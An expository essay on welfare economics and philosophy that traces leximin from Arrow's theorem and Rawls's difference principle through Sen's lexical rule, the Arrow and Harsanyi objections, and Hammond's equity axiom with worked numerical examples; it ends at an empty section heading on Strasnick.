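# The origins of leximin in Rawls's difference principle and social choice theory

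## Maximin and leximin: what the two rules say and how they differ

Leximin is a rule for ranking distributions of well-being, or of whatever else is taken to make lives better or worse. It compares two distributions by the position of the worst-off person in each. If those positions are equal, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin" because the rule works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. Maximin, the simpler rule, compares only the worst-off people.

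Both rules are best known through the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The economist Amartya Sen proposed the lexical version in 1970 and also coined the word "leximin", according to d'Aspremont and Gevers's *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002). Sen applied maximin repeatedly from the bottom upward to break the ties that maximin leaves, according to Mongin and Pivato's *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* (2021). Most formal work on the two rules belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or interests into one ranking for society. The field took its modern form from a negative result, and leximin is one way around it.

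### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* starts from an old puzzle about voting. Three voters must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order. The second ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament. The third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. One majority prefers disarmament to cold war, another prefers cold war to hot war, and a third prefers hot war to disarmament, so majority voting gives a cycle with no best option.

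Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their now standard form. The method must work whatever rankings people hold, and it must produce a proper ranking, without cycles. If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, society must too (weak Pareto). Nobody may be a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's. Finally, the social ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that with three or more options no method meets all five conditions.

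His argument for two people starts by supposing that society once sides with Ann against Bob, ranking x above y when Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y. Suppose Ann ranks the options x, y, z and Bob ranks them y, z, x. Society puts x above y by supposition and y above z because both people do, so it must put x above z, although Bob prefers z to x. By independence, society then ranks x above z whenever Ann does and Bob disagrees. Repeating this step extends the result to every pair of options, which makes Ann a dictator. By the same reasoning, Bob would be a dictator if society ever sided with him against Ann. To avoid a dictator, society must therefore declare a tie whenever the two disagree. But suppose Ann ranks the options x, y, z and Bob ranks them z, x, y. Society puts x above y because both do, and ties y with z because they disagree, so it must put x above z. This is a contradiction,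 because Ann and Bob also disagree about x and z, so society must tie them.

Arrow read the theorem as a result about information. His conditions admit only each person's ranking of the options, so the fact that Ann is far worse off than Bob cannot affect the social ranking. He concluded that if one excludes comparisons of utility between people, every otherwise satisfactory method that works for a wide range of preferences is either dictatorial or "imposed". Under an imposed method, some option can never rank above a certain other option, even if everyone prefers it.

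### What comparisons of level add

Sen widened Arrow's framework by replacing rankings with utility functions, which give each person a number for each option. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns everyone's utility functions into one social ranking. Sen showed that this change alone does not avoid Arrow's impossibility, even when the numbers measure how large one person's gains are relative to that same person's other gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain why in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Independence lets society use only two numbers per person when it ranks two options, but comparing one gain with another takes at least three.

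Comparisons between people do help. Suppose that option x gives Ann 2 and Bob 5, while y gives Ann 4 and Bob 3. If the two scales are comparable, the lowest level is 2 under x and 3 under y, and a rule that favours the worst-off selects y. If they are not comparable, one may just as well write Bob's 5 and 3 as 1.5 and 1, because Bob still prefers x. The lowest numbers are then 1.5 under x and 1 under y, and the same rule selects x. Arrow's framework rules out maximin for exactly this reason: individual rankings do not settle who is worst off. Once it is meaningful to say that Bob in one situation is better off than Ann in another, the rule has a definite verdict. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, conclude that acceptable principles of social evaluation have to use comparisons of some kind. (Invariance axioms, which say what rescalings of utility must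 leave the social ranking unchanged, make the different kinds precise.)

Arrow doubted whether anyone can make such comparisons. The most basic kind, which he later discussed under the name "extended sympathy", is a judgment that it is better to be oneself in one situation than to be somebody else in another. Such a judgment concerns only levels, so it does not require anyone to say how much better one position is than the other.

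### The vocabulary

A utility vector lists everybody's utility in one option, such as (2, 5, 9) for three people. The version of independence used here, which differs slightly from Arrow's, requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities in those two options. Suppose a method for ranking options satisfies independence, covers every possible list of utility functions, and treats two options as equally good if each person has the same utility in both. Blackorby and Bossert report that any such method amounts to a single fixed ranking of utility vectors. Ignoring all other facts about the options is a substantial ethical assumption, but it makes it possible to compare maximin and leximin using only lists of numbers.

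Four further conditions matter for the comparison:

- A ranking satisfies anonymity if only the list of levels counts, and not who holds which level. So (2, 5, 9) and (9, 2, 5) are equally good.
- It satisfies strong Pareto if a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is always an improvement. Weak Pareto covers only changes that make everybody better off.
- It satisfies separability if people who are indifferent between the options have no influence on the ranking. Raising or lowering such a person's utility by the same amount in both options must leave the verdict alone.
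- It satisfies continuity if small changes in utilities cannot produce a sudden reversal. When a sequence of vectors is at least as good as v all the way along, the vector it converges to must be at least as good as v too.

### The two rules

For a vector u, write u(1) for the lowest utility in it, u(2) for the second lowest, and so on up to u(n) for the highest. These are the definitions that Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, use:

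- Maximin: u is at least as good as v if and only if u(1) ≥ v(1).
- Leximin: u is at least as good as v if and only if the two sorted lists are identical, or there is some rank j with u(j) > v(j) and u(i) = v(i) for every rank i below j.

Take (2, 5, 9) and (2, 7, 7). To apply maximin, find the lowest number in each, which is 2 and 2. They are equal, so the two vectors are equally good and the procedure is over. Leximin begins in the same way and finds the same tie, but then moves up one rank, to 5 and 7. Seven is larger, so (2, 7, 7) is better. The third rank, where the first vector is ahead by 9 to 7, never comes into it. (The utilitarian rule, which adds up utilities, gives a tie as well, since both vectors sum to 16.)

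The ranks are positions, which different people may fill in different options. If the first and second persons traded places in the second option, making it (7, 2, 7), leximin would give the same answer. d'Aspremont and Gevers therefore describe leximin as a kind of dictatorship held by a rank instead of a named individual. The choice depends only on the lowest rank at which the two options differ.

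If the worst-off person in u is better off than the worst-off person in v, both maximin and leximin rank u above v. The two rules can differ only when maximin ranks u and v equally. Such ties need not be rare. If one person is the worst off under every available policy, and no policy can help or harm that person, then every policy has the same minimum and maximin ranks them all equally.

### Three differences

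Maximin violates strong Pareto. It ranks (2, 5, 8) and (2, 5, 9) as equal, although the third person is better off in the second vector and nobody is worse off. It satisfies weak Pareto, since a change that benefits everybody raises the minimum. Leximin satisfies both conditions. If one vector is at least as high as another for every person and higher for somebody, its sorted list is higher at the first rank where the two lists differ. In this example the lists first differ at the third rank, so leximin ranks (2, 5, 9) above (2, 5, 8).

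Maximin also violates separability, the requirement that people unaffected by a choice should not change how the options are ranked. Suppose that two people face a choice between (4, 4) and (3, 5), and a third person has the same utility either way. If the third person is at 1, the full vectors are (4, 4, 1) and (3, 5, 1). Both have a minimum of 1, so maximin ranks them equally. If the third person is at 10, the minimums are 4 and 3, and maximin ranks the equal split first. Leximin ranks the equal split first in both cases, because the third person's level appears in both sorted lists and cancels out. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives a similar example and remarks that separability is more demanding than it first appears, so one may not always want to impose it.

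Maximin has the advantage of being continuous, which leximin is not. Compare (1 + 1/k, 2) with (1, 10) for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The worst-off person has 1 + 1/k in the first vector and 1 in the second, so leximin ranks the first vector higher for every k. As k grows, the first vector approaches (1, 2). But leximin ranks (1, 2) below (1, 10), because the worst-off tie and 2 is less than 10. The ranking therefore reverses at the limit, which continuity rules out. Maximin also ranks the first vector higher for every k, but it ranks the two vectors equally at the limit, which continuity allows.

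The practical value of continuity is easy to overrate. Nobody measures well-being exactly, and a tiny error can reverse a ranking even under maximin, which is continuous. For example, maximin ranks (1.001, 2) above (1, 10) but (0.999, 2) below it. As the first number rises from 0.999 to 1.001, maximin's ranking passes through a tie at 1, whereas leximin's reverses without one.

### No formula for leximin

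Economists often express a ranking by a social welfare function, a formula W that gives each utility vector a number, with higher numbers for better vectors. (Arrow used the same phrase for his method of turning individual rankings into a social one.) For maximin, the formula is the minimum utility, which is continuous. Because of the jump, no continuous formula can represent leximin. If one did, W(1 + 1/k, 2) would exceed W(1, 10) for every positive integer k, so by continuity W(1, 2) would be at least W(1, 10). But leximin ranks (1, 2) below (1, 10), so W(1, 2) would have to be smaller.

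Endriss, citing a result in a 1988 book by the economist Hervé Moulin, notes that no real-valued function represents leximin, not even a discontinuous one. The standard argument for this kind of ordering starts by assuming that such a function W exists for two people. For each real number t, leximin ranks (t, t + 2) above (t, t + 1), so W must give the first vector a higher number, and the interval between the two numbers contains a fraction. For a higher value of t, both vectors rank above both of the earlier ones, so the intervals for different values of t never overlap. Each real number t would therefore correspond to a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so W cannot exist.

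Endriss describes a weighted sum that approximates leximin. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives each rank a fixed fraction of the weight of the rank below it. With a fraction of one tenth, (2, 5, 9) scores 2 + 0.5 + 0.09 = 2.59 and (2, 7, 7) scores 2.77, so the sum ranks (2, 7, 7) higher, as leximin does. As the fraction shrinks toward zero, the ranking converges to leximin, but for any fixed fraction a large enough gain at a higher rank outweighs a loss at the bottom. At one tenth, (1, 22) scores 3.2 and beats (2, 2), which scores 2.2, although leximin prefers (2, 2).

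Leximin remains usable despite this, because its definition still ranks any two vectors. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) argues that orderings of this type in general remain usable for policy where no numerical representation is available.

### Strong Pareto or continuity

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity, an axiom that favours the worse-off of two people in certain conflicts. Bosmans and Ooghe show that if one keeps anonymity and Hammond equity but replaces strong Pareto with weak Pareto and continuity, the only ranking left is maximin. Anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity therefore has to choose between strong Pareto, which leads to leximin, and continuity, which together with weak Pareto leads to maximin.

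Their main theorem uses an axiom even weaker than Hammond equity. The axiom applies when one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off. In such cases, raising the worst-off person and lowering the others to a new common level, still above that person, must not make things worse.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Take u = (3, 4, 5) and v = (1, 9, 20). To show that u is better, place the vectors z = (2, 2.5, 2.5) and w = (1.5, 21, 21) between them. u is better than z by weak Pareto, because everybody has more in u. z is at least as good as w by the equity axiom, because the worst-off person rises from 1.5 to 2 and the others, who fall from 21 to 2.5, still have more than that person. w is better than v, again by weak Pareto. So u is better than v. The same construction works whenever the minimum of u is higher than that of v, using anonymity to reorder the entries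 where needed.

Leximin satisfies every condition considered so far. Continuity matters only when u and v have equal minimums. In that case, adding any tiny amount to everyone in u makes it better than v, and subtracting any tiny amount makes it worse. As the amount shrinks to zero, continuity requires u and v to tie. Leximin violates continuity when it breaks this tie.

Leximin can also be derived without strong Pareto. Bosmans and Ooghe note that their theorem yields leximin with only weak Pareto if continuity is replaced with separability, the requirement that unaffected people have no influence on the ranking.

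### What the rules share

The two rules still agree on the most controversial point. Any gain to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who stay at or above that person's new level. Both rank (11, 11, 1000, 1000) above (10, 100, 1000, 1000), so a gain of 1 for the worst-off person justifies a loss of 89 for the next. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, the standing criticism of both rules is that they give the worst-off this absolute priority. The priority does not justify a loss that pushes somebody below the old minimum, because that person would then be worse off than anyone was before. Neither rule recommends taking from the better-off when nobody gains, though maximin is indifferent to it if the minimum does not change.

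Bosmans and Ooghe point out that (11, 11, 1000, 1000) is the more unequal of these two vectors by several standard measures, including the Gini index. Although economists usually describe maximin and leximin as the extreme egalitarian rules, both can favour a change that increases measured inequality, as long as the person at the bottom gains.

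## From Rawls's difference principle to Sen's lexical rule, 1958–1974

Rawls developed his theory in essays from 1958 onward and gave it its full form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted a systematic alternative to utilitarianism, which he thought had dominated moral philosophy partly because its critics never built one. His subject was the "basic structure" of society, the constitution, economic system and other major institutions that assign rights and shape what people can expect from life. The difference principle is much narrower than maximin as social choice theorists define it, which ranks any two lists of numbers.

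### The difference principle

Rawls proposes two principles of justice. The first gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged (the difference principle) and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Under fair equality of opportunity, equally talented and motivated people have the same prospects whatever their class of birth.

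Liberty comes first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle. Once a society can secure the basic liberties, no gain in income justifies giving one up. Rawls called this kind of ordering "lexical". (Leximin is a lexical ordering too, but of people's positions instead of principles.)

The "least advantaged" are a group, not the unluckiest individual. Rawls compares the life prospects of representative people, such as an entrepreneur and an unskilled worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he first identified the least advantaged either as unskilled workers or as people at half the median income. The entrepreneur's better prospects are justified only if reducing them would leave the worker even worse off, for example by weakening incentives to innovate. Rawls did not try to establish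 how often this is true. He also excluded from the difference principle cases in which someone divides goods among needy people they know.

Rawls measures prospects by primary goods, the things he supposes any rational person wants whatever else they want. The social ones are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. Health and intelligence are also primary goods, but he calls them "natural" because institutions control them less directly. He combines the social goods into an index. He admits that weighting them takes some intuition, but thinks only the weights for the lowest group matter, since people in higher positions usually have more of everything.

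This makes it easier to compare people. A utilitarian has to know how much each person gains or loses. Rawls argued that the difference principle requires one only to find the lowest position and judge whether a change makes the people in it better or worse off. Both are ordinal judgements, which rank positions without measuring the distance between them. If unskilled workers are lowest under one economic system and small farmers under another, one must also compare the two groups' prospects, which also requires only a ranking. Rawls did not rely much on this advantage. He thought that even if somebody could measure happiness exactly, the real question would be whether society should maximize it.

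### Two lines of support

The direct moral case for the difference principle starts from a market society in which every career is legally open to everyone. Incomes there depend heavily on family and luck, which Rawls considers morally arbitrary. Fair equality of opportunity would reduce the influence of class, but incomes would then depend on who was born with marketable talents. Rawls sees no more reason to accept that than the influence of class. The difference principle lets talented people earn more, but only on terms that help those who have least. Rawls does not require an equal division, which would also remove the arbitrary advantages, because some inequalities pay for training and reward effort, and can leave everyone with more.

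He regarded these remarks as preparation for his main argument, which concerns a hypothetical choice. In the "original position", people agree on principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even what they value in life. Nobody can tailor the principles to their own case, so Rawls counts whatever they would agree to as just.

To explain what they would choose, Rawls uses a rule for decisions under uncertainty, also called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. In his example, one decision yields −$700, $800 or $1,200, depending on which of three circumstances holds. Another yields −$800, $700 or $1,400, and a third yields $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third, which also has the highest average if the three circumstances are equally likely. But if the bad circumstance has one chance in ten and the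 other two are equally likely, the second decision yields $865 on average and the third only $680, yet maximin still selects the third.

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a poor way to decide. He thought it made sense when the chooser cannot estimate probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces intolerable outcomes under the other options. He argued that the original position has all three features. His two principles secure a satisfactory minimum, whereas utilitarianism might in some conditions justify serfdom or serious losses of liberty.

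That last point supports equal liberty more strongly than it supports the difference principle. A rival society could protect basic liberties, fair opportunity and a decent minimum income, and otherwise maximize average utility. Nobody there would face an intolerable outcome, so the case for extreme caution no longer holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later accepted that the decision rule alone cannot justify the difference principle, and he relied more on reciprocity. The difference principle does not allow the better-off to gain at the expense of the worst-off, whereas the rival society allows it as long as the minimum stays in place. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called the standard of equity and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and had given reasons for the standard that did not depend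 on the rule.

### The lexical version

In 1968 Rawls, Sen and Arrow taught a joint course on social justice at Harvard. *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone, 2011) quotes Sen's recollections of it. Rawls had a manuscript of *A Theory of Justice*, Sen was writing *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, and each read the other's work. Sen remembered being the only person in the seminar who defended comparisons of utility between people. Arrow was uneasy about them, and Rawls preferred to compare primary goods.

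Sen's 1970 book included the lexical rule that avoids maximin's conflict with strong Pareto. A year later, Rawls cited a footnote in the book when he stated his own "lexical difference principle", which applies the same procedure to the welfare of representative people. He added that he would always use the difference principle in its simpler form.

The simpler form is enough if people's prospects are "close-knit", meaning that nobody's prospects can change without changing everybody else's. Rawls discusses this together with "chain connection", which means that whenever an advantage for the best-off raises the lowest position, it also raises every position in between. Suppose a society has three classes of equal size and five possible arrangements, with prospects as follows.

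| Arrangement | Unskilled | Semiskilled | Entrepreneurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Q | 12 | 15 | 20 | 47 |
| R | 14 | 18 | 30 | 62 |
| S | 14 | 20 | 40 | 74 |
| T | 13 | 21 | 50 | 84 |

Chain connection holds here because both the unskilled and the semiskilled gain in moving from P to Q and from Q to R. It would fail in a move from Q to an arrangement with prospects of 13, 14 and 25, where the unskilled gain but the semiskilled lose. Rawls would still prefer that arrangement to Q, because he does not give those who are better off a veto over benefits to the least advantaged.

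Close-knitness fails from R to S, where both higher classes gain but the unskilled stay at 14. Maximin ranks R and S equally, while the lexical version prefers S. Rawls claims that a society which fully satisfies the difference principle is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Under the simple form, R satisfies the principle but is not efficient, so the claim requires either close-knitness or the lexical version.

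Rawls called such ties conceivable, "however likely or important in practice", but did not say that they are rare. He explained that he had assumed close-knitness to keep the principle simple. The lexical version has a drawback for his theory. When there is a tie at the bottom, one must also weigh the primary goods of the next position, so the index can no longer concern the lowest group alone.

Rawls's judgements about imperfect societies can differ from maximin's ranking. He would call Q "just throughout", because every advantage of the better-off helps the unskilled, even though a better arrangement is possible. He would call T unjust, because lowering the entrepreneurs' prospects would help the unskilled, and he thought this a worse fault than falling short of the best arrangement, other things equal. Yet maximin ranks T above Q, by 13 to 12. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian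 Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, observes that Rawls's principles describe an ideal and do not by themselves rank the societies that fall short of it.

### The objections of Arrow and Harsanyi

Arrow objected to the absolute priority of the worst-off. Some medical procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require them, as long as nobody else fell below the patients' level.

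Rawls had considered a similar objection, that the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the rich might depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replied that the difference principle does not apply to such abstract possibilities. He argued that in a competitive economy with equal liberty and open careers, raising the prospects of the better-off would, up to a point, continue to help the worst-off, and great disparities would not last. Arrow thought this clearly false, since a government can easily cut top income taxes and welfare payments at the same time. He added that if everybody's prospects did rise together, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies.

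Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, answer that Arrow confused close-knitness with chain connection and missed the qualification "up to a certain point". Chain connection covers only changes that help the lowest group, so Arrow's tax cut is not a counterexample. In the move from S to T in the table, as in that tax cut, the entrepreneurs gain and the unskilled lose. Chain connection still holds, but the utilitarian rule selects T, which has the highest total, while maximin selects R or S. Arrow's example does count against Rawls's confidence that extreme conflicts will not arise. That confidence rests on a prediction about how institutions behave, and chain connection does not support that prediction.

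The economist John Harsanyi had used a choice under ignorance to defend utilitarianism in the 1950s. He assumed that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone, so the expected utility of joining a society is its average utility. Rawls denied that the choosers have any basis for such probabilities. He also thought it reasonable to be cautious when a whole life is at stake, but Arrow points out that the utilities in Harsanyi's argument already reflect aversion to risk. If people dread poverty, its utility is already low. That leaves the question of whether a rational person can treat every uncertainty as a probability, which Arrow describes as unresolved. In *Between economics and philosophy*, Carvajalino and Igersheim (2026) use archives to show that Rawls and Harsanyi argued from 1964 until the late 1990s, and that a technical dispute about choice became one about the moral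 foundations of justice.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked both the decision rule and the moral principle. He argued against the rule by imagining a New Yorker with a dull job at home and an offer of an excellent one in Chicago. Because the plane to Chicago might crash, maximin requires choosing the dull job, however small the risk. Rawls could accept this because he had limited the rule to special circumstances.

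Harsanyi argued against the difference principle as a moral principle by describing two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while Patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months. Harsanyi concluded that the difference principle requires giving the drug to B, the less fortunate patient, while common sense and utilitarianism favor giving it to A.

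Harsanyi's conclusion requires that B be worse off than A if neither is treated, perhaps because cancer has already spoiled more of B's life. If dying now would be equally bad for both patients, the worst outcome is the same whoever gets the drug. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, while leximin goes on to compare the survivors and favours treating A. Another of Harsanyi's examples avoids this complication. A society can spend a surplus either on teaching higher mathematics to a gifted person or on training that would slightly help someone with a severe intellectual disability. If the disabled person is the worst off either way, both maximin and leximin require the training.

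Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He replaced the two patients with several hundred thousand people competing for a country's medical resources, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change.

Rawls distinguishes designing institutions from dividing goods among known individuals, and the question about numbers does not address that distinction. But a health system is an institution, so the enlarged example still needs an answer. Part of the answer is that Rawls counts health as a natural good and identifies the least advantaged by their social goods, so a wealthy cancer patient is not among them. Harsanyi's cases do count against a principle that measures advantage by overall well-being instead.

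### Sen's comparison of Rawls with Bentham

Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, used the same measure as Harsanyi but looked for faults in both Rawls's approach and utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham helped found. Sen considered how to divide a fixed income among several people, assuming that each person's welfare depends only on their own income and rises more slowly as that income grows. He tested the utilitarian rule, maximin and what he then called the "lexicographic version" of maximin against three axioms. According to Gilardone, Sen called this version "leximin" from 1976.

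The weak equity axiom requires that if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are equal, the best division of income must not give that person the smaller amount. The utilitarian rule can violate this. Suppose Ann's welfare is the square root of her income, and Bob, who has a disability, gets half as much welfare as Ann would from any income. With 100 to divide, total welfare is highest when Ann has 80 and Bob has 20, because another unit of income would then add the same welfare for each of them. Bob has less income and also gets less welfare from it. Maximin and leximin instead give Bob 80 and Ann 20, which makes their welfare equal.

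The symmetry preference axiom applies to people who benefit from income in the same way. Under this axiom, any transfer from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement if it does not reverse their positions. Maximin violates the axiom when a third person is poorer than both. It ranks incomes of (1, 4, 10) and (1, 6, 8) equally, whereas leximin ranks the second list higher.

Both maximin and leximin violate the joint transfer axiom. Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 11 and 100. Transferring 30 from the richest and 1 from the poorest to the middle person changes the incomes to 9, 42 and 70. The axiom requires that some combination of this kind, with a large enough transfer from the richest and a small enough one from the poorest, be an improvement. Maximin and leximin reject every such combination because the lowest income falls.

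Sen showed that the axioms are compatible, since a rule that minimizes the Gini index of inequality satisfies all of them. He did not propose this rule as a theory of justice, and it ignores differences in how people benefit from income. He argued that utilitarianism uses only gains and losses of welfare, that maximin and leximin use only levels, and that a complete theory would use both.

Sen offered the weak equity axiom as a moderate requirement, based on welfare levels but without leximin's absolute priority for the worst-off. It is still quite strong, because it protects Bob's share even if extra income does almost nothing for him. In 1973 Sen had published a stricter version, under which Bob must receive more income than Ann. By 1979 he accepted that this version was stronger than necessary for the case against utilitarianism. Hammond later generalized the axiom beyond the division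 of income.

### From primary goods to utility

In his paper, Sen calls a rule about welfare "Rawlsian", although Rawls's rule was about primary goods. Rawls's wording may have encouraged the confusion, since he states his lexical principle in terms of maximizing "welfare", although two sections later he defines people's prospects by an index of primary goods. Gilardone finds that Sen first acknowledged the difference in 1979, in a footnote to his article *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture he gave in May of that year, Sen (1979) says that people often attribute the rule of maximizing the lowest utility to Rawls, and adds "Except by John Rawls!"

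The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Suppose Ann and Bob represent two groups of equal size. The utilitarian rule gives Bob 20, and leximin applied to utility gives him 80. The difference principle, applied to income alone, gives each 50, because Bob's disability does not affect the index. Expensive tastes do not affect it either, so the principle gives nothing extra to people who need champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with a sandwich and beer. Rawls thought this was right, because he expected people to adjust their aims to their circumstances.

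Sen accepted that expensive tastes create no claim to more income, but thought it a serious fault to treat disability in the same way. He argued that people differ so widely in health, climate and working conditions that equal goods can leave them with very unequal lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later agreed that the same index would be unfair to people with serious disabilities. He assigned their care to fair equality of opportunity and other principles, and restricted the difference principle to people whose needs fall within the normal range.

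## Hammond's equity axiom and the first derivations of leximin, 1975–1976

Sen's weak equity axiom applied only to the division of a fixed income. Peter Hammond, then a lecturer at the University of Essex, turned it into a condition on any choice between two options. He showed that this condition, together with a few standard ones, implies leximin. Like Sen, Hammond measured advantage by welfare, so his theorem does not concern Rawls's own principle, which is about primary goods.

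Hammond came to the problem through Arrow's theorem. In Mongin's interview *Peter J. Hammond* (2021), he recalls reading Sen's 1970 book in the autumn of 1971. Its later chapters suggested to him that the first step toward any notion of equity was to add information about who is better off than whom. But a rule that always favours the best-off person can also use that information, so Hammond needed a further axiom to exclude such rules.

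### The axiom

The axiom, which economists now call Hammond equity, covers conflicts between two people when everyone else is indifferent. If one of the two is worse off than the other under both options, the option that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good. Formally, a vector u is at least as good as v whenever there are two people, i and j, such that

vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ

and everyone else has the same utility in u as in v. So (3, 4) is at least as good as (2, 10), although one person gains 1 and the other loses 6. The size of the gain does not matter, and (2.001, 4) is also at least as good as (2, 10). D'Aspremont and Gevers use a stronger version, in which u must be strictly better.

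Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), describes Hammond's axiom as an extension of his own, and the earlier example of Ann and Bob shows what it adds. When Ann has an income of 80 and Bob has 20, their welfare is about 8.9 and 2.2. An equal division gives them 7.1 and 3.5. Bob is worse off than Ann either way and prefers the equal division, so Hammond's axiom ranks it at least as high. Sen's weak equity axiom requires only that Bob's income not be the smaller one, so it doesn't require any transfer beyond equal division. Hammond's axiom still applies past that point, because Bob is worse off even when he has 60 and Ann has 40. It ranks each further transfer to Bob as at least as good, until he has almost 80 and their welfare is almost equal. It also ranks every pair of divisions along the way, whereas Sen's axiom restricts only the best one. Hammond's axiom applies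 to choices that have nothing to do with income as well.

In the interview, Hammond says that the idea was essentially already in Sen's 1973 book *On Economic Inequality*, if not in the work of Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton in 1920. The Pigou–Dalton principle approves a transfer from a richer to a poorer person in which the poorer person gains exactly what the richer one gives up. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, point out that this equality means nothing if utility numbers show only who is better off. Stretching part of the scale can make the gain larger than the loss, but the two people still end up closer together however the scale is stretched, and Hammond's axiom relies only on that.

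They also derive what the strict version of the axiom implies when combined only with anonymity. The two conditions settle a comparison exactly when leximin agrees with its mirror image, a rule that first compares the levels of the best-off and ranks the lower one as better. Hammond equity is therefore a principle about narrowing gaps, and by itself gives the bottom no more importance than the top. The priority for the worst-off comes from adding strong Pareto, under which more utility is better. If the numbers measured shares of unwanted waste, so that less was better, the same equity axiom would lead to the mirror image instead.

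### The theorem and its proof

Hammond started from an "extended ordering", a single ranking of positions such as being Ann under option x and being Bob under option y. D'Aspremont and Gevers restate his result in terms of utility functions, using a stronger equity axiom. In their version, a social welfare functional must be leximin if it covers every possible list of utility functions and satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and the equity axiom. Without the equity axiom, the conditions would allow many rules, including the utilitarian rule.

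These conditions include no invariance axiom. Someone who accepts Hammond equity and the other conditions is therefore committed to leximin, whether they believe that gains and losses of welfare are perfectly measurable or that only levels are comparable.

The proof uses an axiom about two people to settle a conflict between one person and everyone else. Compare (2, 3, 3) with (1, 10, 10). The axiom does not apply directly, because all three people have something at stake. But one can move from the second vector to the first in steps:

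1. Start from (1, 10, 10). Raise the first person to 1.4 and lower the second to 3. The third person is indifferent, so by Hammond equity (1.4, 3, 10) is at least as good.
2. Raise the first person to 1.8 and lower the third to 3. Now the second person is indifferent, so (1.8, 3, 3) is at least as good as (1.4, 3, 10).
3. Raise the first person to 2. Nobody loses, so by strong Pareto (2, 3, 3) is strictly better than (1.8, 3, 3).

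Since the social ranking is transitive, (2, 3, 3) is better than (1, 10, 10). A rule about two people therefore lets one person's interests override everyone else's. Each use of the equity axiom weighs the first person's interests against those of only one other person, while the third is indifferent, so the other two people's losses are never counted together.

If more people oppose the change, the argument only takes more steps. To lower a million people from 10 to 3, one divides the first person's rise from 1 to 2 into a million and one parts. This works because the axiom sets no minimum on the gain that can justify a loss.

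The same method handles ties at the bottom, and with anonymity it covers every comparison leximin makes. To show that (1, 5, 6, 6) is better than (1, 4, 50, 50), one raises the second person from 4 to 4.3 and then to 4.6, each time lowering one of the people at 50 to 6. The person at 1 is indifferent throughout. Strong Pareto covers the last step, from 4.6 to 5. If people occupy different ranks in the two options, anonymity allows one to sort both vectors first. If the sorted lists are identical, anonymity makes the options equally good.

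The intermediate vectors need not be options that society actually faces. An unrestricted domain includes cases in which such options exist, and independence ensures that their presence does not affect the ranking of the original two.

A finite chain cannot reach everyone when there are infinitely many people. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) consider infinite streams with one utility number per generation. They describe an explicit ranking of these streams that satisfies Hammond equity and strong Pareto if the possible utility levels contain no endless descending sequence. They note that if the levels do contain such a sequence, nobody can explicitly construct a ranking that satisfies Hammond equity and even weak Pareto. In *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*,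 Fatalini and Serafin (2026) show that assuming there are rankings with strong Pareto and a limited form of anonymity is weaker than assuming there is a voting system for infinitely many people that meets Arrow's conditions.

### Strasnick and the other proofs of 1975

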